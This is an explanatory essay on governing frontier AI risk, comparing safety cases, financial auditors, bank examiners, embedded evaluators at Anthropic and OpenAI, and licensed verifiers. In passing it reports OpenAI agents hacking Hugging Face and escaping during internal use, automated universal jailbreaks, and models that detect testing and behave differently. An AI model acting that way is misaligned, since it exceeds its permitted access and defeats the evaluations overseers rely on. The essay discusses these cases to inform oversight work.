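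An argument that safeguards keep a model safe is harder to maintain than an argument that the model is incapable of serious harm. A claim of inability stays true until someone finds a way to draw more capability out of the model, but safeguards have to withstand new attacks every day. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, its researchers introduced an automated technique in February 2026 that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The safeguards argument also fails if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, since anyone who has the weights can remove many of the safeguards.

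*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, set out OpenAI's first guidelines for safety cases. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

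Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* made safety cases part of the company's process. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. During research, the main protection is keeping the model in a closed environment. During staff use, OpenAI relies mainly on testing the model's behaviour and monitoring it closely. After release, it also has to prevent misuse by customers.

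Covering training and staff use is an improvement on the 2024 template, which dealt only with release, because OpenAI's agents did much of their known damage in 2026 during training and testing. The main difference from nuclear power is that a British reactor operator needs the regulator's agreement, whereas OpenAI can proceed on its own judgement.

### Can a safety case become a ritual?

Critics of borrowed methods worry that a company will fill in the forms without understanding the danger. This has happened even with a familiar technology. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. They had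 left about 40% of the hazards unresolved.

The danger is probably greater for AI, because reviewers have less experience to draw on when judging whether an argument is plausible. A table like the one with experts A, B and C looks much more scientific than the three opinions it is based on. Jackson and colleagues report scepticism at the workshop about very detailed models, which can give a false sense of accuracy when the underlying data are poor. Ziosi and colleagues likewise warn that a single score can hide uncertainty.

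Supporters reply that decisions about AI rest on assumptions anyway, and that a written model at least exposes them. Jackson and colleagues think building a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it reveals missing evidence and the stages at which an attack is easiest to stop. Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions can be proved wrong. If modelers predict a tenfold rise in damage and none follows, they have to explain why, whereas a company that predicts a "significant" rise can defend almost any outcome.

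This reply is convincing only if outsiders can read the model and somebody has the authority to act on its faults. The Nimrod safety case was also written down, and investigators used it to trace what had gone wrong, but only after the crash.

A published forecast could be checked against reports like those on cyberattacks in Britain. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote in September that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase markedly since September. The agency said attackers had become faster and more persistent, and their costs had fallen, partly because cheap, capable open models were widely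 available. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. An analyst who tracked only the hardest task the best model could solve would probably have missed this increase, because the change was mostly in how many attacks criminals could afford to attempt.

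## Can auditors and examiners check AI companies?

OpenAI approves its own safety cases, so readers have to trust that the evidence behind them is sound. In finance, auditors hired by the company and bank examiners who work for the state check what a company claims about itself. AI governance has borrowed a little from each profession. New York City made employers hire auditors for their recruitment software, but few of the employers that researchers checked had published an audit. Anthropic has let outside evaluators into its offices, where they found that one of its public statements understated how fast AI was speeding up its research. But no law requires the company to keep them there or to act on what they find.

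### Auditors and bank examiners

A listed company pays an accounting firm to check its accounts every year. The auditor tests a sample of transactions, confirms balances with banks and customers, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts contain any error large enough to mislead an investor. Auditors follow published standards, so readers know roughly what a clean opinion means. Investors can sue a careless auditor, and in the United States a public board inspects the auditors' files.

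The obvious weakness of auditing is that companies pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit, and approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the inspection board and barring auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. In 46% of the audits the board inspected in 2023, the auditor still had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, although the board deliberately picks many of the riskier audits.

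A bank examiner is a public official. American law lets federal examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. Regulators keep permanent teams inside the largest banks, and one agency alone had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. Examiners rate each bank and tell its managers what to fix. If the managers don't comply, the regulator can order changes, impose fines and remove executives. The public sees very little of this, because the ratings and reports are confidential.

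Even with these powers, examiners do not always prevent large losses or bank failures. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives in 2012 while 65 examiners were stationed at the bank. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Its examiners had seen many of the problems, but their superiors had not forced the bank to fix them.

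### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias within the year before using it, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software at least ten business days in advance.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. Suppose it selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.21/0.30 = 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.7 and keep using the software.

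For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. At most 5% of the employers had published an audit, but nobody can say how many of the rest broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software.

The city's rules make that decision easy. They apply only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters read the CV as well as the score can conclude that the score is just one factor among several, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. It has a reason to conclude this, because a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations.

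New York State's comptroller found in an audit published in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was also weak. The city agency responsible had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants cannot easily complain about software they have not been told about. When the state auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring software did not reach the right agency.

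Hiring software should have been one of the easier kinds of AI to audit, because the calculation is simple enough to work and the software has a known use and a countable result. The scheme failed mostly because employers could leave it without giving a reason. The city could require every employer that uses scoring software to register it and to justify in writing any decision not to audit it, which would at least give inspectors a list to work from.

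### Why evaluators moved inside the companies

Outside researchers used to test a frontier model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, because that happened much earlier in development. It adds that a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company before release, and that much depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the finished model does not cover. These are good reasons for evaluators to work inside the company, though Apollo Research stands to gain from that work.

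In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive this access, and compared the evaluators to resident bank examiners. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR staff equipment and a workspace. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive details, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it cannot veto METR's conclusions.

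OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is much narrower than an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the arrangement is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests, and OpenAI decides whether it may see more.

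Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research may publish information from a conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the evaluators can report that OpenAI declined.

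In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (MPR News, 2026), critics said this was far less than Altman had promised. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

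Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish any results about such models. This restriction seems especially harmful because the public will learn least about internal use, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least ask management about it.

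Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Its research may make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't an independent check on the company.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

The best evidence on what inside access can achieve is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. If AI does more and more of the work of building better AI, progress could become too fast for people to supervise.

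METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing use and staff numbers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

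METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's evaluators guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

The figure is quite uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

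*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump but no lasting change of pace. The scores of the unreleased internal models rule out that reading, so access to those models made a real difference.

METR also compared Anthropic's public account with its private one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

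METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. Similarly, a financial auditor might accept a company's profit figure but object to how the accounts describe a large debt. Nobody could have raised METR's objection from the public risk report alone.

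On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it was relying on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, though Anthropic may have been about to reach the same conclusion without it.

### What Anthropic redacted

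Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow the acceleration. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

Readers of company accounts also rely on an auditor's opinion without seeing the working papers. But they know which standards the auditor followed, and the inspection board can read the papers, whereas no public body has the right to read METR's working papers.

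On 27 November, a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it could not provide the report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that the risk of helping competitors was a reason not to publish the evidence but did not prevent a committee from reading it in private.

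Byrne has the stronger argument, provided the committee can keep information confidential. A bank could not refuse its examiner in the same way. Mowshowitz backs a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would turn the request into a legal demand.

### How embedded evaluators compare with real examiners

| | Financial auditor | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
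|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The client's board | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who pays? | The client | Usually banks, through compulsory fees | Not Anthropic, apart from free use of its models | Not OpenAI, apart from computing and equipment |
| Access | Whatever the audit needs | All the bank's affairs | Broad, but not unrestricted | A few models and selected tests |
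| What is public? | A short opinion | Formal orders, but not examination reports | A detailed report | A report on released models only |
| Can the company redact it? | No | Not applicable | Yes, if the information is not public | It can request redactions of non-public information |
| Power to compel | Can refuse a clean opinion | Can demand records; the regulator can order changes | None | None, but it can appeal to a board committee |

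METR publishes far more than a bank examiner does, which matters because publicity is the only pressure it can apply. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He says that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that its staff have friendships with people at AI companies that would probably disqualify an accountant. METR itself disclosed these social ties, and also that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff.

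Gyges wrote in September, two months before METR criticised Anthropic's public wording. A captured evaluator would probably not have done that, so Gyges's doubts about independence look somewhat weaker now. His point about authority stands, because Anthropic could have ignored everything METR wrote. METR also had two and a half full-time staff on the question, while one banking agency had 65 people at a single bank.

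Funding will matter more as the work grows. METR can refuse developers' fees because donors support it, and it reported about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also sells AI services to businesses, so it has more reason than a charity to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

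### Licensed private verifiers

Several lawmakers want to require outside checks on AI developers without building a large new regulator. Under their proposals, the state would set safety outcomes and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, that compete to certify developers against them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the nonprofit Fathom has turned a version by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation. Supporters argue that officials understand AI less well than developers do and that fixed rules go out of date. They say specialist verifiers could keep up with the technology, and competition would push them to improve their methods.

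Weil describes how far this idea had progressed by July 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, failed. Virginia told a state commission to study the idea. Connecticut went furthest, with a law that lets its consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers in a multiyear pilot. Certification there will help a company in court without fully protecting it.

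Under these schemes, the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take their securities to whichever agency would rate them highest. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. A legal shield makes the problem worse because the developer then cares more about getting the certificate than about safety.

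Supporters reply that the state can revoke the licence of a verifier that is too lenient, and that a verifier with a bad reputation will lose business. They also cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose tests manufacturers pay for and consumers trust. Weil answers that toaster buyers demand honest tests because they are the ones a toaster might burn, whereas a frontier model may harm people who never bought anything from its developer. He adds that a government that knew enough to catch lenient verifiers would have little need for them, and he proposes using insurers instead.

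An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that Weil is too pessimistic about licensing. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories cut their pollution. The regulator only had to take the choice and payment of auditors away from the companies and check a sample of the measurements, which did not require it to become an expert in every factory.

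New York could use this method for hiring software almost unchanged, since a second auditor with the same applicant records should get the same impact ratio. It would work less well for frontier models. METR's alternative analyses of the same Anthropic data gave estimates of the acceleration ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If a verifier reported 1.1 and an inspector later got 2.9, the state could not easily tell whether the verifier had been lenient or had honestly chosen a different method. Connecticut could still assign verifiers at random and pay them from a common fund, because neither step requires agreement on how to measure the risk.

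## What do people from these professions contribute, and what must they learn?

However Connecticut chooses and pays its verifiers, it has to find people who can do the work. Practitioners from older fields can bring three kinds of knowledge:

- formal technique, such as drawing an event tree or calculating a premium
- institutional knowledge, which is knowing how companies and agencies behave under a rule, including how firms get round it and how inspections go wrong
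- knowledge of the hazard, such as which step in making a weapon usually defeats a beginner

Knowledge of how institutions behave seems to transfer best, because AI companies respond to deadlines, lawsuits and competitors much as other companies do. A tax inspector who had never used a language model might have warned New York that employers would find a way to avoid its hiring law. People usually have to rework their techniques for AI, and their knowledge of specific hazards applies mainly where AI is a new way to cause a familiar harm. The evidence is a handful of careers, and people whose move into AI failed are harder to find.

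### Techniques that needed rebuilding

Heidy Khlaaf, who had worked on safety audits for nuclear power plants (Öko-Institut, *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*), was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021 (AI Now Institute, *How AI Safety Took a Backseat to Military Money*). There she led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes computer code. A nuclear engineer starts from what each part is supposed to do and asks what happens if it fails. Codex had no fixed function, so OpenAI's 2021 paper on the model sorted the hazards by type of harm, including programmers' over-reliance on faulty code, security flaws and effects on employment.

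OpenAI therefore used this kind of analysis at least once. The AI Now Institute's staff profile, *Heidy Khlaaf*, calls her framework "a de facto methodology used across AI labs", but the institute is her current employer and gives no examples.

Elham Tabassi came to AI risk governance from standards work. At NIST she developed a widely used measure of fingerprint image quality, and later led the work on the AI Risk Management Framework. Her team could check a fingerprint score by seeing whether matching software recognised the finger. NIST had no such check for AI in general, so the framework sets no scores and lacks the measurement that made the fingerprint work so useful. It has still found users, such as the Texas legislature.

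An actuary's methods needed less change when the AI system had a narrow task. Dorothy Andrews had more than 25 years of experience in actuarial and statistical modelling when she joined the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which supports American state insurance regulators. NAIC's *Dorothy Andrews* (2021) describes her job as analysing the models insurers use to set prices, training regulators and reporting to them. Most of these models are statistical ones of a kind she already knew.

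She has also led discussions of how to apply the association's model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. About half of the states had adopted the bulletin in full or in part by the time of Hilton's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, several states have launched or planned pilots of a questionnaire about insurers' AI systems, data and governance. Committees produced the bulletin and the questionnaire, so it is hard to say how much of either is her work. The job is also getting less familiar as insurers move from models that predict to models that act. Working group papers from August 2026, published by NAIC, record a discussion of how expectations should change in response.

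Rajiv Dattani was a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, where he specialised in risk and regulation and led work in the global insurance sector, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He became chief operating officer of the AI evaluator METR before co-founding the insurer AIUC. AIUC had no long claims record to base prices on, so it relies on its tests of each customer's AI agent. The voice software company ElevenLabs has bought a policy on this basis, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). The sale does not establish that the company's agents became safer.

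### What practitioners know about organisations

AI Now's 2024 panel on an "FDA for AI" included former officials, doctors and scholars of the agency. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* reports that many of them concluded AI did not need an FDA, "at least not in that exact form". Their advice about how companies behave was more useful. *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation?*, an earlier AI Now memo, argues that compulsory documentation would make AI firms examine their own practices and give regulators something to enforce later. The panel did not try to reach a consensus, and its ideas have not become law.

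Tabassi's recent advice is also largely institutional. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a frontier AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy replied that AI companies should not fund decisions about what "safe" means. They also proposed tying several years of company funding to guaranteed model access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its money or its models. Someone familiar with credit-rating agencies before 2008 could have made the first point. The White House was reviewing a similar proposal at the time, but the article's influence is unknown.

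People who carry out impact assessments learn things that templates leave out. Data & Society, an American research institute, has run pilots with governments, charities and companies since 2023. Its paper *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* describes a product that changed drastically twenty minutes before the first workshop with the public. In other pilots, the staff involved lost their jobs or hurried because their contracts were ending. The researchers worried that their presence might lend approval to a harmful system, yet some partners told them that having them there made it easier to say no. A legislator who knew this might require a new assessment after any late change to the product, and a named official to keep the records when staff leave.

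Planning has the weakest record of people moving into AI risk governance. The closest case is Shazade Jameson, a social scientist specialising in city administrations and lead co-author of UN-Habitat and Mila's *AI and Cities* (2022), a guide for local governments. Jameson (2025) argues that cities should involve affected residents from the design stage, and that some frameworks for responsible AI are too narrow for this. This is sound planning advice, but the publication of the 2022 guide does not show that any city followed it.

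Toronto offers better evidence of what planning experience can do. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, won the right to plan a sensor-filled district on 12 acres of the waterfront, then proposed one covering about 190. Waterfront Toronto, the public development agency, made it return to the original site in 2019. Planners are used to developers who ask for more land once talks begin. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in 2020 and blamed economic uncertainty, while School of Cities' *Building AI Governance in Municipalities from the Ground Up* (2026) credits resistance by citizens.

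### When knowledge of the hazard carries over

Microbiologists can use their existing knowledge to judge whether a chatbot's correct answer about a pathogen would help an attacker or only cover the easy part. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore recommends putting subject experts at the centre of AI safety governance. It cites the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly reviews advances in chemistry that could affect the treaty banning these weapons. It also recommends that AI safety institutes work with biosecurity and intelligence bodies, then turn secret findings into guidance that others can use.

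For systems that make decisions about people, the expert may be a welfare caseworker who knows which mistakes leave a family unable to pay rent. But no profession has decades of experience with AI agents that get around their developers' controls, and a nuclear engineer's knowledge of how pipes corrode doesn't help with that problem.

### How expertise reaches regulators

*Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, compares five ways for regulators to get outside knowledge. The table adds examples from AI where there are any.

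| Route | Gain for the regulator | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | A specialist works inside the office | Hopes of an industry job may affect decisions | Canada's plan to bring 50 outside leaders into government |
| Advisory panel | Several disciplines, fairly cheaply | Officials can ignore it, or industry can dominate it | The EU's Scientific Panel on AI |
| Sandbox | Direct experience of a product | High cost, and possible favouritism | Norway's work with its welfare agency |
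| Public consultation | Evidence from many sides | Rich organisations can write better submissions | The EU's code for general-purpose models |
| Research partnership | Contact that lasts | Dependence on the partner's money or facilities | Britain's Catapult innovation centres |

Fellowships resemble secondments, except that a foundation often pays. The American nonprofit Horizon, for example, places fellows with technical knowledge in Congress and federal agencies. This avoids the problem of low public salaries but gives the funder some influence over which specialists officials hear from.

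The evidence on secondments is mixed. Von Knebel cites research finding that companies often preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, which gives an ambitious official a reason to be competent and strict. But he also cites evidence that commissioners who later joined industry became more favourable to it in their final year in office. He suggests that governments consider barring regulators, for at least two years after they leave, from working for companies they oversaw.

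A two-year ban on working in much of the industry would be hard to combine with the contracts the EU offers. In July 2026, the European Commission (2026) advertised jobs in its AI Office with initial contracts of one year, extendable to six years in total. A specialist who left after the first year would be banned for twice as long as she had held the job. A shorter ban for junior staff, with a rule against handling a future employer's case, might deter fewer applicants.

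The AI Office has recruited some strong researchers, but slowly. It advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and had not filled the post by May 2025, according to Euronews (2025). In June 2026, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 staff worked on AI safety. The European Commission lists technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists and economists among the office's staff. The list does not mention safety engineers or auditors, though they may be among the technology specialists.

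They can also contribute through the Scientific Panel, whose 60 members advise the AI Office for two years at a time. The members have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and social effects, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Panels can still lean towards industry. Von Knebel recalls that an earlier EU expert group on AI had only four ethicists among its 52 members and dropped its proposed "red lines" for autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens.

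He also says that higher private salaries make it hard for regulators to recruit, though he gives no figures. *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) reports a median salary of $221,000 for technical AI governance roles in the technology sector. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that sells certificates, surveyed more than 1,600 people for the report in March and April 2025, and at least 77% of them held one. The figure may therefore be too high for the field as a whole. It also leaves out research salaries at frontier developers, which are the more serious competition for a regulator that needs model testers.

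### Who does AI governance work now?

Most of the people doing AI governance inside companies seem to come from privacy, law and IT. Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, used a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. They asked which department had primary responsibility for AI governance:

| Department | Share |
|---|---|
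| Privacy | 22% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% |
| IT | 17% |
| Data governance | 10% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% |
| Security | 5% |

This was another IAPP survey, so the privacy share is probably too high. Its figures on staff shortages also need discounting, because IAPP sells training and its co-publisher, Credo AI, sells AI governance software. Although only 10 of 671 respondents said they would need no more staff in the next year, only 8% said their organisation was recruiting an AI governance professional at the time. An older IAPP article predicted demand for "hundreds of thousands" of such professionals without showing how it got the number.

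Independent researchers found a similar overlap with privacy work. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, analysed 1,143 American privacy job advertisements from June to August 2025. More than half mentioned AI, though the researchers counted any advertisement that contained a phrase such as "machine learning", whatever the job involved. Employers often added AI governance to an existing privacy job. The researchers searched only for privacy-related job titles, so the study cannot show how many AI governance jobs go to engineers or auditors.

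A privacy officer already knows how to run an assessment and get answers from a reluctant product team, but she may know little about the model. In the 2024 survey, 49% of respondents named poor understanding of AI as an obstacle, which tied for the most common answer.

### What newcomers have to learn about AI

A newcomer first has to learn that a test score depends on which tasks the testers choose, which tools they let the model use and how many attempts they give it. In OpenAI's 2021 tests, Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each. A regulator who took the first figure as the limit of the model's ability would badly underestimate what an attacker could do with the model by trying repeatedly and checking which attempt worked.

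A good test result may also fail to predict how a model behaves in use. The model may have seen the questions during training, or users may give it longer and messier tasks than the test did. It may even detect that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies to testers sometimes included statements that it thought it was being tested.

Car regulators faced a version of this problem when Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately written software to do this, and investigators could find it in the code. But an AI model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, and researchers cannot yet reliably find such behaviour by inspecting the model. An experienced inspector would know to be suspicious, but would need help designing a test that looks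 like ordinary use.

Test results also go out of date quickly. At the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that frontier models can complete grows nearly sixfold in a year. The European Commission took almost that long to appoint its Scientific Panel after inviting applications in June 2025. An old result can mislead even if the model hasn't changed, because a customer may give the model better tools than the testers did.

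Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single model on a single date. This addresses the problem of expiry but has the same weakness as a management system certificate, so a regulator would still need people who can run fresh tests and judge the results.

### Does technical knowledge matter more?

Some people would conclude that regulators should hire machine learning researchers first and teach them about institutions later. Nguyen and colleagues think the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way. The careers described above partly support hiring researchers first, because none of these people started with only a lawyer's or manager's knowledge of how companies behave. Khlaaf has a doctorate in computer science, Tabassi is an engineer, Andrews builds statistical models, and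 Dattani had worked at an AI evaluator before he helped set up an insurer.

Yet expertise in building AI does not guarantee expertise in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek power or resources. The survey also found that 58% did not know the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot easily check. Some may have understood these problems under other names. Zico Kolter, the machine learning professor who leads OpenAI's safety panel, told Fortune (2025) that very few people, even in his own field, had foreseen how fast AI's abilities and risks would grow.

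Safety researchers from outside computer science have a broader objection. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that computer scientists naturally treat safety as a problem for the technical tools they know. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that older safety fields also have plenty of technical safeguards, along with rules and workplace cultures that make people use them. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Khlaaf said that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped them well before they reached the company's data (AI Now Institute, *Related Press*). Her remedy required no new discovery about language models, though it is easier to say this afterwards.

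How much people from these professions can contribute, and how much they must learn, depends on what the regulator has to decide. A lawyer who must take the developer's word on whether a frontier model can break into a hospital's network is a poor check. But if the regulator has to ensure that the developer reports a break-in promptly, it needs someone who knows how bad news gets delayed inside a company. A machine learning researcher was no better placed than anyone else to foresee that OpenAI's warning about Medicare would sit unread in an inbox for public tip-offs. For hiring software, an experienced labour inspector may need only a few days' training in statistics, because they already know where employers keep their records and which questions they avoid.
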